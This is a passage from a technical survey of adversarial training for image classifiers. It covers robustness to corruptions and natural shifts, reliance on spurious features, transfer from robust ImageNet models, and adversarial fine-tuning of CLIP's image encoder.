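| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| AugMix | 95.0 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 52.3 |
| AugMix with RLAT | 94.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

The gains are large on CIFAR-10 but very small on ImageNet-100 unless RLAT is combined with AugMix. Kireev and colleagues chose the budgets based on accuracy on the same corruptions they report, but choosing them on separate corruptions gave the same results. Even with these small budgets, accuracy on fog and contrast fell. Average accuracy on weather corruptions still rose, so a group average can hide the loss on fog just as the overall average does.

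### Standard and adversarial training with the same architecture

Liu and colleagues compared standard and adversarial training on full ImageNet, using a budget of 4/255. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 models. Each cell in the table gives the result for standard training first, then adversarial training. The ImageNet-C score is 100 minus mCE, with AlexNet, an early network, as the baseline, so higher is better in every column. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

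| Architecture | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 / 66.1 | 23.3 / 15.3 | 35.4 / 40.3 | 7.4 / 13.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.5 / 70.1 | 40.4 / 18.5 | 44.2 / 42.0 | 12.0 / 13.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2 / 72.4 | 30.7 / 24.4 | 40.5 / 47.2 | 10.3 / 16.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 / 78.1 | 55.4 / 40.7 | 53.5 / 59.4 | 23.9 / 25.2 |
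| ViT-B | 75.8 / 73.4 | 34.3 / 36.6 | 32.8 / 50.7 | 10.9 / 22.2 |

Adversarial training lowered the ImageNet-C score of every convolutional network here, but it usually raised accuracy on renditions and always raised it on stylised images. One would expect this if the networks rely less on fine texture and more on overall shape. But on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, ConvNeXt-L's accuracy dropped from 41.3% to 14.1%.

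ViT-B looks like an exception on ImageNet-C, but this may be because the standard ViT-B used for comparison is weak. That model's clean accuracy is about 7 points lower than that of Rebuffi and colleagues' standard ViT-B16. Liu and colleagues took most of their standard models from public releases, so the standard and adversarially trained models can differ in training recipe as well as in the use of adversarial examples.

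ImageNet-C scores also depend on how the images were saved. The public version stores them as JPEG files, which adds compression to every corruption. Ford and colleagues found that one network trained with noise had 57% accuracy under severe Gaussian noise on images they had corrupted themselves, and 10% on the public files.

Some studies adjust for clean accuracy by measuring effective robustness, which is how far a network's accuracy on shifted images exceeds what its clean accuracy would predict. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which tests whether predictions stay correct across similar video frames. A network with a positive score can still be less accurate on shifted images than a standard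 network, because the score is relative to a prediction based on its own lower clean accuracy.

### Accuracy under attack on shifted images

All the accuracies so far in this comparison are for shifted images that nobody has attacked. A robust network should also resist attacks on such images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured both kinds of accuracy for 706 robust models. They used 23 shifts in the images, made up of the 15 corruptions and eight other test sets, four each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tried six attacks that differed from those used in training, for example by recolouring or warping the image. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied non-robust features.)

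For most types of image shift, accuracy on shifted images rose almost linearly with accuracy on ordinary test images, both with and without an attack. Gains in accuracy without an attack carried over more fully than gains under attack, as two CIFAR-10 networks show. Without an attack, a TRADES network had 66.5% accuracy on shifted images and 84.9% on ordinary ones, while the WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained with generated images had 76.0% and 93.2%. The WideResNet's lead therefore grew from 8.3 points on ordinary images to 9.5 on shifted ones. Under attack, the TRADES network had 31.6% accuracy on shifted images and 52.6% on ordinary ones, while the WideResNet had 44.4% and 70.7%, so its lead shrank from 18.1 points on ordinary images to 12.8 on shifted ones.

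The relationship was weaker for noise, fog and contrast, which are among the corruptions that adversarial training affects most. On foggy ImageNet images, robust accuracy rose only about 1 point for every 10-point gain on ordinary images. Li and colleagues extend the lines to a network with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images and predict at most 66% robust accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. That is a long extrapolation, since the best CIFAR-10 network in their main comparison had 70.7% robust accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on ordinary images did not predict robust accuracy on shifted ones at all.

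Some networks fell far below the general trend. HAT, which gained clean accuracy by pulling the decision boundary closer, lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points.

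## Does adversarial training increase reliance on spurious features?

Some shifts place objects in unfamiliar settings rather than degrading the image, as noise and fog do. A classifier trained on photographs of cows in pastures may fail to recognise a cow on a beach because it relied partly on the grass. Grass is a spurious feature here, meaning one that correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. A core feature, such as the animal's shape, determines the label in every setting.

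Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training often increases reliance on spurious features. One might expect it to reduce that reliance, since it discourages the use of fragile patterns and some researchers have blamed adversarial examples on spurious correlations. But a spurious feature needn't be fragile. Turning a pasture into a beach takes a far larger change than the usual attack budgets allow, so adversarial training can encourage a network to rely on the background.

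### Why an adversary can make a spurious feature worth using

Moayeri and colleagues prove their main result for linear regression. The inputs X are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and the target is Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W, where W is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The true weights θ* are zero on every spurious feature. An adversary with budget ε can shift the prediction of a model with weights θ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, and it always shifts it in the direction that enlarges the error. Averaging the enlarged squared error over the data gives the adversarial loss

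$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*) + \sigma_w^2$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary mean squared error, p specifies the norm that limits the adversary, and q specifies the dual norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The constant $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36$. The loss therefore depends on the ordinary error and on the size of the weights, measured by the ℓq norm. This is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 adversary, the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ adversary, as in the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 adversary.

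Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, both exactly equal to y in the training data, and y has mean 0 and variance 1. The weights (1, 0), which use only the core feature, and (½, ½), which use both, each predict y perfectly. Their ordinary error is zero, so their adversarial loss is $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$. The ℓ2 norm is 1 for the first set of weights and 0.71 for the second, so the loss under an ℓ2 adversary is half as large for the model that uses both features. The ℓ1 norm is 1 for both, so the loss under an ℓ∞ adversary is the same for either model.

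That changes if the spurious feature is tripled to 3y. A weight of ⅓ on it is now enough to predict y, and an ℓ∞ adversary that moves the feature by ε moves the prediction by only ε/3. Training against this adversary now favours dropping the core feature altogether. The table gives the losses for ε = 0.5. The last column is the squared error on unperturbed inputs in a new setting where the spurious feature has the same mean and variance but is no longer related to y.

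| Size of spurious feature | Weights (core, spurious) | Loss, ℓ2 adversary | Loss, ℓ∞ adversary | Error after the correlation breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as core | (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Same as core | (½, ½) | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| Three times core | (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Three times core | (0, ⅓) | 0.028 | 0.028 | 2 |

With the weights (½, ½), the error is half the difference between two unrelated quantities of variance 1, so its mean square is 0.5. With (0, ⅓), the error is the whole difference, and its mean square is 2. The second model therefore does worse than always predicting zero, which would give a mean squared error of 1.

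Both features are perfect predictors in this example, so every split of the weight between them gives zero error in standard training. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the spurious feature is enough to make standard training put all the weight on the core feature, giving weights of (1, 0). At the original scale with ε = 0.5, ℓ2 adversarial training still spreads the weight across both features. Compared with (1, 0), the weights (0.6, 0.4) raise the ordinary error from zero to 0.006 but lower the adversarial loss from 0.25 to 0.18. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the same weights have a loss of 0.32, while (1, 0) has a loss of 0.25, so ℓ∞ training keeps all the weight on the core feature.

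Moayeri and colleagues explain the pattern as a game between the model and the adversary. If the model uses only core features, an ℓ2 adversary can concentrate its whole perturbation budget on them, which makes the unperturbed spurious features useful even though they predict less well. If the model uses both, the adversary has to divide its budget between them. An ℓ∞ adversary doesn't face this trade-off, because it can change every feature by ε at the same time.

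Moayeri and colleagues checked this numerically with two core and three spurious features, measuring reliance as the share of the squared weights on the spurious ones. With ℓ1 and ℓ2 adversaries, this share grew with the perturbation budget. With an ℓ∞ adversary, the model did not use the spurious features until the researchers scaled them up. They then disturbed the correlations at random and compared the model with one that could use only core features. Before the disturbance, either model could have the lower loss, but the disturbance always did more harm to the model that could use all the features.

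The theorem assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. Backgrounds roughly fit this assumption, but an object's colour doesn't. The theorem also describes the adversarial training loss on unlimited data, so it leaves out the effects that the earlier explanations attribute to small training sets.

### Twenty ImageNet networks

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested public ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with five budgets for each norm. The clean accuracy of the ResNet-50s ranged from 74.1% at the smallest ℓ2 budget to 54.5% at the largest ℓ∞ budget, compared with 75.8% for the standard network. Each ℓ2 budget has a matching ℓ∞ budget with similar clean accuracy. For example, the ResNet-50 scored 62.8% with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and 63.9% with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Clean accuracy is therefore unlikely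 to explain differences between the norms.

The first test compared accuracy on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions leave the object in its usual surroundings, with accuracy on ObjectNet. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet and consists of photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Accuracy on ImageNet-C fell roughly in proportion to clean accuracy, but accuracy on ObjectNet fell by more, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to reliance on spurious features.

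This is suggestive, but ObjectNet changes more than backgrounds. A chair photographed from above has a different outline, so a network that relied on shape alone could fail too. The ratio to clean accuracy is also a rough control. If weaker standard networks also have lower ratios on ObjectNet, some of the extra loss would simply reflect lower clean accuracy, and two standard networks are too few to tell. (The ImageNet-C average, moreover, covers noise, blur and digital corruptions but leaves out weather, and with it fog, on which adversarially trained networks do particularly badly.)

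ImageNet-9 isolates the background better. It groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background. In one version the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other from an image of a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger gap than the standard network with the same architecture, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones did.

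Absolute gaps probably understate the effect, because a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. Relative to accuracy on matching backgrounds, the drop was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget and 9.7% for the standard one.

Waterbirds is a two-class dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The background matches the bird's habitat in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network's features, trained a new last layer on Waterbirds, and measured how much accuracy dropped on birds with mismatched backgrounds. The drop was larger than in the standard network for all ten ℓ2-trained networks and for six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones, and it grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget.

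The adversarially trained features may still encode the bird despite this result. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that standard networks trained on Waterbirds perform badly on birds shown against the wrong background, but reach close to 94% accuracy, even in their worst group, when the background is removed. Their features encode the bird well, and retraining the last layer to emphasise it greatly improves accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues trained the last layer on images where the background nearly always matched the type of bird. A fairer test of the features would be to also train the last layer on balanced images and check whether the difference between standard and adversarial training remains.

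Two other tests added noise to different parts of an image. A network that relies on the object should lose more accuracy when the noise covers the object than when it covers the background. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, larger budgets under both norms made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only ℓ2 training had this effect. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that spurious features are smaller in scale when there are 1,000 classes, because a slight change in a background can then make it typical of another class. That would fit the theorem, but they didn't measure the scale of these features.

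Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, doubt noise tests of this kind. They note that earlier studies added noise to core and spurious regions of ImageNet images without finding a significant difference in accuracy. They prefer to test whether a network still predicts the class when shown photographs that contain only the spurious feature, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird.

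Together, the tests are good evidence that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues found the same tendency in a Wide ResNet-50 and in five other architectures. The evidence that ℓ∞ training does so is weak. Five or six out of ten is about what one would expect if it had no consistent effect. Some ℓ∞-trained Wide ResNets even had smaller gaps than the standard one, which Moayeri and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain.

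### When perturbations reduce the reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer an explanation for such cases. Their data have two features. The core feature forms two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The spurious feature does too, but it falls in the cluster that matches the label only with probability ζ. For each feature they define the separability

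$$m = \mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

where μ and −μ are the centres of the two clusters and Σ is the covariance within each. A large m means that the clusters are far apart relative to their spread, so the feature is easy to classify.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes as the model trains, so Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with a two-stage proxy. They first fit a linear classifier to clean data and use its gradient to perturb every training example once. They then fit a new classifier to the perturbed data and test it on clean data in which the spurious feature is useless (ζ = 0.5). If the new classifier does better than the first on this test data, the perturbations have reduced reliance on the spurious feature.

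A simplified version of their formula shows how this can happen. In this version, the weight of each feature is proportional to its average agreement with the label. Suppose both features have cluster centres at 1 and −1, and the spurious one matches the label 60% of the time. The averages are 1 for the core feature and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the spurious one. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 moves every feature 0.1 towards the wrong class, so the averages become 0.9 and 0.1. Subtracting the same amount from both reduces the smaller average by a larger proportion, so the weight of the spurious feature relative to the core one falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

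Suppose the spurious feature has centres at 3 and −3 and matches the label 95% of the time, while the core feature has centres at 1 and −1. The spurious feature's average is then 2.7, a stronger signal than the core feature's, and the same perturbation raises its relative weight from 2.7 to 2.9. If the centres are swapped, the relative weight falls from 0.30 to 0.28, even though the correlation is just as strong. An ℓ2 perturbation is proportional to the classifier's weights, so in this simplified version it shrinks both averages by the same fraction and leaves the relative weight unchanged.

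The full analysis supports most of this. When the bias in the training data was moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test data over a wide range of separabilities. When the bias was severe, they helped only if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one, and if the spurious feature was more separable, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations could lower accuracy. ℓ2 perturbations improved accuracy in a few settings, but Wang, Pan and Wang attributed these gains to noise because they didn't appear in neighbouring settings.

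Wang, Pan and Wang then repeated the comparison with ordinary adversarial training and got similar results. But all the tests used linear classifiers on two-dimensional synthetic data. The budget in the theoretical calculations was 0.01, while the cluster centres were between 0.5 and 3 and the standard deviation was 1, so the gains and losses must be small. They didn't test photographs, because they know of no good way to measure how separable a feature is in real data.

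### What the disagreement turns on

The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that ℓ∞ training can increase reliance on a spurious feature that is large compared with the core one. They differ mainly in how much a standard model already relies on the spurious feature. In the regression of Moayeri and colleagues, the core features carry all the available information about the target, so the best standard model gives the spurious ones no weight, and adversarial training cannot reduce that reliance further. In the Gaussian clusters of Wang, Pan and Wang, the core feature sometimes indicates the wrong class, so a standard classifier also uses the spurious one, which leaves room for adversarial training to reduce that reliance. The Gaussian model is more realistic on this point, because standard image networks do use backgrounds, as their positive gaps on ImageNet-9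 show.

Scale and separability are also easy to confuse. Multiplying a feature by 3 leaves its separability unchanged, because its centres and spread grow together, but an ℓ∞ adversary then needs three times the budget to disturb it as much. Wang, Pan and Wang always set the spread to 1 in their calculations, so a more separable feature is also a larger one, and their results can't show which property matters. An experiment that varied the two independently would settle this, at least for linear models.

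The evidence for real networks is only indirect. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) kept the bird's predictive power in Waterbirds fixed and varied how easily a network could pick up the background, for instance by changing the bird's size or removing patches or colour from the background. These changes affected even networks pretrained on ImageNet, so a network's reliance on a feature doesn't depend only on how strongly the feature correlates with the label. The experiments did not vary adversarial training, so they don't show how it interacts with the ease of picking up a feature.

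The choice of norm may cause a different problem. In the regression theorem, an ℓ∞ adversary penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which tends to concentrate weight on a few inputs. Image networks seem to do something similar. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) discusses earlier work by Ranjie Duan and colleagues, who found that the predictions of ℓ∞-trained networks depend very unequally on different pixels. Covering a few of the most important pixels, or adding noise to them, harmed these networks more than standard ones. An ℓ∞-trained network may therefore be easy to disrupt with noise or occlusion even if it depends no more on the background than a standard network does. The paper proposes training the network so that its input gradients point in similar directions to a standard network's. It reports that this improves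 resistance to noise and occlusion while preserving adversarial robustness.

All of these effects may be small compared with the effect of the training data. Neuhaus and colleagues searched for harmful spurious features in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and found 322 of them in 233 ImageNet classes. Most also caused standard networks to misclassify images. For example, bird feeders are visible in at least 15% of the training images of hummingbirds, and both standard and adversarially trained networks classify a feeder with no bird as a hummingbird.

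Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion with 89 models in *Spuriosity Rankings*. They ranked the images of each class by how strongly spurious cues were present and compared accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. The classes with large differences were mostly the same across models, which suggests that training data matters far more than training method. They write in the introduction that adversarially trained models are the least biased and that this agrees with earlier work, but it would contradict the 2022 results of Moayeri and colleagues, from the same research group. The same sentence lists CLIP, a family of image-text models, as the most biased, so it may have the two in the wrong order.

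### One perturbation for a whole domain

If the training data come from several settings, or domains, a learner can use the differences between them to identify spurious features. Invariant risk minimisation, a method from Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every domain. If grass appears with cows in one domain and with sheep in another, no single weight for grass is optimal in both, so the method discourages its use.

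Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, adapt adversarial training to the same purpose. Their domain-wise adversarial training gives all the images in a domain e one shared perturbation $\delta_e$, chosen to raise the domain's average loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_e \max_{\|\delta_e\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_e}\, L(\theta, x+\delta_e, y)$$

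For small budgets, ordinary adversarial training adds a penalty of ε times the average length of the loss gradient. The domain-wise version averages the gradients within each domain and penalises the length of that average. Suppose two images from one domain have the gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Each has a length of 1.41, so the ordinary penalty is 1.41ε. The average gradient is (0, 1), so the domain-wise penalty is ε, and it falls entirely on the direction that the images share. Xin and colleagues argue that images from one domain mainly share their background, while the shapes of objects vary from image to image and cancel out in the average. They also prove that the penalty used in practice for invariant risk minimisation is the square of a reweighted domain-wise penalty, apart from a term that comes from the network's offsets.

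They tested the method on four datasets with ℓ2 perturbations. In Coloured MNIST and NICO, the link between the label and a spurious feature (the colour of a digit, the context of an object) changes between domains. In PACS and Terra Incognita, the test domain has a style or a location that is absent from training. These are the accuracies in the test domains:

| Training | Coloured MNIST (%) | NICO (%) | PACS (%) | Terra Incognita (%) |
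|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.2 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 42.0 |
| Domain-wise adversarial | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |

Ordinary adversarial training scored below standard training on both datasets with a changing correlation, and matched or slightly beat it on the other two. Moayeri and colleagues would predict this pattern for an ℓ2 adversary, but the losses are only 0.6 and 1.6 points, and the reported uncertainty for the standard networks on NICO is also 1.6 points.

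The domain-wise method's only large gain, on Coloured MNIST, depends on how Xin and colleagues chose the final model. They picked the one that did best on the test domain, which nobody could do in practice. When they chose by accuracy on the training domains instead, the method scored 52.1% and standard training 52.0%. Both scored about 10% on this two-class task in the domain where the colours are reversed, so both were following the colour almost every time.

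The gain was also small on images like those of ImageNet-9. Xin and colleagues trained models on objects with backgrounds from the same class and tested them on objects with random backgrounds. Domain-wise training scored 72.6% and standard training 71.9%, a difference of about 29 images out of 4,185. They also found that too large a budget damages the core features. On NICO, raising the budget above 0.1 lowered accuracy by several points in most settings.

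Xin and colleagues didn't measure accuracy under attack. A single perturbation for a whole domain is much weaker than one designed for each image, so there is little reason to expect their networks to resist ordinary attacks. The method uses techniques from adversarial training to reduce reliance on backgrounds, but no one has shown that it does so in a network that is also robust.

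## What happens when robust features are reused or pretrained encoders are hardened?

People usually adapt a network trained on ImageNet to a new task with fewer labelled images, such as recognising aircraft models, rather than use it to classify ImageNet's own thousand classes. The quality of its features then matters more than its ImageNet accuracy, and adversarial training often improves those features. But CLIP can classify many kinds of image without adaptation, and adversarial fine-tuning lowers its accuracy on most of the tasks researchers test.

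### Robust ImageNet networks on new tasks

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained four ResNets of different sizes on ImageNet, using both standard training and ℓ2 adversarial training at several budgets. They then adapted the networks to 12 other datasets in two ways. Fixed-feature transfer freezes the network and trains a new linear classifier on its features. Full-network transfer starts from the trained weights and updates all of them. The table gives clean accuracy on six of the datasets, using the best architecture and, for adversarial training, the best budget for each.

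| Target dataset | Fixed features, standard (%) | Fixed features, adversarial (%) | Full network, standard (%) | Full network, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| Cars | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Food | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |
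| Mean of all 12 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

With fixed features, adversarial training gave higher accuracy on all 12 datasets, though by less than a quarter of a point on three. The two CIFAR datasets accounted for more than half of the total gain, and the other ten gained 2.7 points on average. With full-network transfer, the average gain fell to 0.8 points, presumably because retraining every layer can repair weaker features.

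The adversarially trained networks also had an extra setting to tune, the budget. Salman and colleagues chose it with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, so luck in the adaptation runs can't explain the gains. A new task would still require a search for a good budget.

The gains came despite large losses on ImageNet. In one architecture, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after full-network transfer from 96.08% to 97.27%. Among networks trained with that budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy on the source dataset separately improve transfer. If so, a method that recovered clean accuracy without reducing robustness should produce features that transfer even better.

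Adversarially trained weights were also a better starting point for detecting and outlining objects in photographs. However, one of these comparisons used the best of twelve adversarially trained networks but only one standard network.

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) adapted four ImageNet ResNet-50s, one standard and three adversarially trained, to six datasets. They retrained only the last layers, varying the number of clean, labelled training images from 100 to 25,600. The network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 beat the standard one on all six datasets. Its lead was widest when images were scarce and on the two datasets least like ImageNet, SVHN (house numbers) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Both kinds of network take the same amount of computation to adapt, but the robust one takes considerably more to train in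 the first place.

### The budget and the size of the details

The best budget in Salman and colleagues' experiments was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and about a tenth of that for most of the other datasets. They suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the differences between classes are. In their example, two classes differ only in one pixel, which is 0 in one class and δ in the other. A network that has learned to ignore every change smaller than ε can't separate the classes if δ is less than ε.

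Image size matters here because the networks take images of ImageNet's size, so a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR image must be enlarged to seven times its width. Each original pixel then covers about 49 pixels, and the Euclidean distance between any two images grows roughly sevenfold. An ℓ2 budget of 3 on the enlarged image therefore corresponds to about 0.43 on the original, close to the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images of all 12 datasets to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again, larger budgets worked well for every dataset.

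That experiment also suggests that the biggest gains, on CIFAR, may come partly from a disadvantage for the standard networks. Enlarged images contain no fine detail, and standard networks depend on fine detail more than adversarially trained ones do. All six of Utrera and colleagues' main datasets also consist of small images that were enlarged. They also tested Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs, after reducing its resolution, and the robust network scored 83.7% against 79.1% for the standard one. The gains on Cars and Aircraft in the table are better evidence that robust features help with detailed photographs.

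Utrera and colleagues report that CIFAR needs a smaller budget than other datasets, which seems to contradict Salman and colleagues. But they were comparing ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, which allow perturbations with Euclidean lengths of about 6 and 12 on an image of ImageNet's size, both well above 3. Their other datasets show digits, characters and clothes, which are recognisable from coarse shapes. The ℓ2 budget of 3 did better than either ℓ∞ budget. They also cite an earlier study by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, in which a network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255 transferred to CIFAR worse than a standard one.

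It is still unclear why robust features transfer well. Utrera et al. and Salman et al. both suspect that these features are closer to the ones people use. Utrera et al. estimated which training image had most influenced each prediction on CIFAR-10. That image belonged to the same class as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. Reliance on shape can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which removes texture, transferred worse than adversarially trained networks on every dataset Salman et al. tried. Training on random noise of limited size also improved transfer, but less than adversarial training did. Both groups used ResNets trained on ImageNet labels, so their results may not extend to larger networks or to ones trained without labels.

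### Why CLIP's image vectors can't move freely

CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which turn pictures and sentences into vectors in the same space. In pretraining, it learned from 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its own text similar vectors. To classify a photograph, one writes a sentence for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose sentence has the most similar vector:

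$$\hat y = \arg\max_k\, s_k(x), \qquad s_k(x) = \frac{f(x)^{\top} g(t_k)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_k)\|}$$

Here $t_k$ is the sentence for class k, and $s_k$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with "cat" at 0 degrees and "dog" at 40. A photograph of a cat at 15 degrees is closer to "cat", so CLIP classifies it correctly. Now suppose fine-tuning rotates every image vector by 10 degrees and leaves the text vectors alone. The photograph is now at 25 degrees, closer to "dog", so CLIP misclassifies it.

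The rotation hasn't destroyed any information. The angles between image vectors are unchanged, and a new linear classifier trained on the rotated vectors would be just as accurate as one trained on the originals. This is one reason why changing the features can help transfer learning but harm zero-shot classification. Transfer learning fits a new last layer to the changed features, whereas zero-shot classification compares them with fixed text vectors.

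### TeCoA, FARE and PMG-AFT

TeCoA, by Chengzhi Mao and colleagues, applies ordinary adversarial training to this procedure. It perturbs labelled images, usually from ImageNet, and trains the image encoder to match each one with the sentence for its class:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log\frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x+\delta)}}\Big]$$

The loss depends only on an image's similarity to the sentences for the fine-tuning classes. It pulls every photograph of a dog towards the same sentence but doesn't constrain where the photograph lies relative to sentences about food or cars.

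FARE, by Christian Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor sentences. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, give its loss as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

where $f_0$ is the original image encoder. A perturbed image should have the vector that the original CLIP gave its clean version. Since δ = 0 is within the budget, a low loss also means that clean images have hardly moved.

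PMG-AFT, by Sibo Wang and colleagues, keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two penalties on the predicted class probabilities P. For a perturbed image x′, they are

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(x')\,\|\,P_0(x')\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(x')\,\|\,P_\theta(x)\big)$$

The first keeps the new encoder's predictions for a perturbed image close to the original encoder's predictions for the same perturbed image. The second keeps them close to the new encoder's own predictions for the clean image, much as TRADES does.

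In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet with each method and tested it on 14 other datasets. They used a perturbation budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual budget for ImageNet.

| Image encoder | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03 | 0.05 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 20.97 |
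| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 33.89 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 32.17 |

FARE loses 2.6 points of clean accuracy and TeCoA loses 10.7, but FARE is much less robust. PMG-AFT beats TeCoA on both measures. At 4/255, a much larger perturbation, none of the methods kept CLIP's accuracy under AutoAttack above 2.5%. Another method in the comparison, TGA-ZSR, had 37.9% accuracy under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, so its apparent robustness came from a weak test.

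The loss of clean accuracy doesn't appear on the fine-tuning dataset. PMG-AFT raised clean accuracy on ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning, from 59.75% to 61.74%, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs from some of the same classes, from 29.71% to 12.32%.

### Fine-tuning on web images and captions

Xing and colleagues propose to harden CLIP with the same kind of data and the same loss as in its pretraining. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses one million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public web collection, because CLIP's own training data are not public. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image i and caption j in a batch of N pairs, the loss is

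$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

where τ is a fixed scale. The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second picking the right image for each caption. The attack perturbs all the images in the batch together to raise this loss. Training then lowers it by updating the image encoder, with the text encoder frozen.

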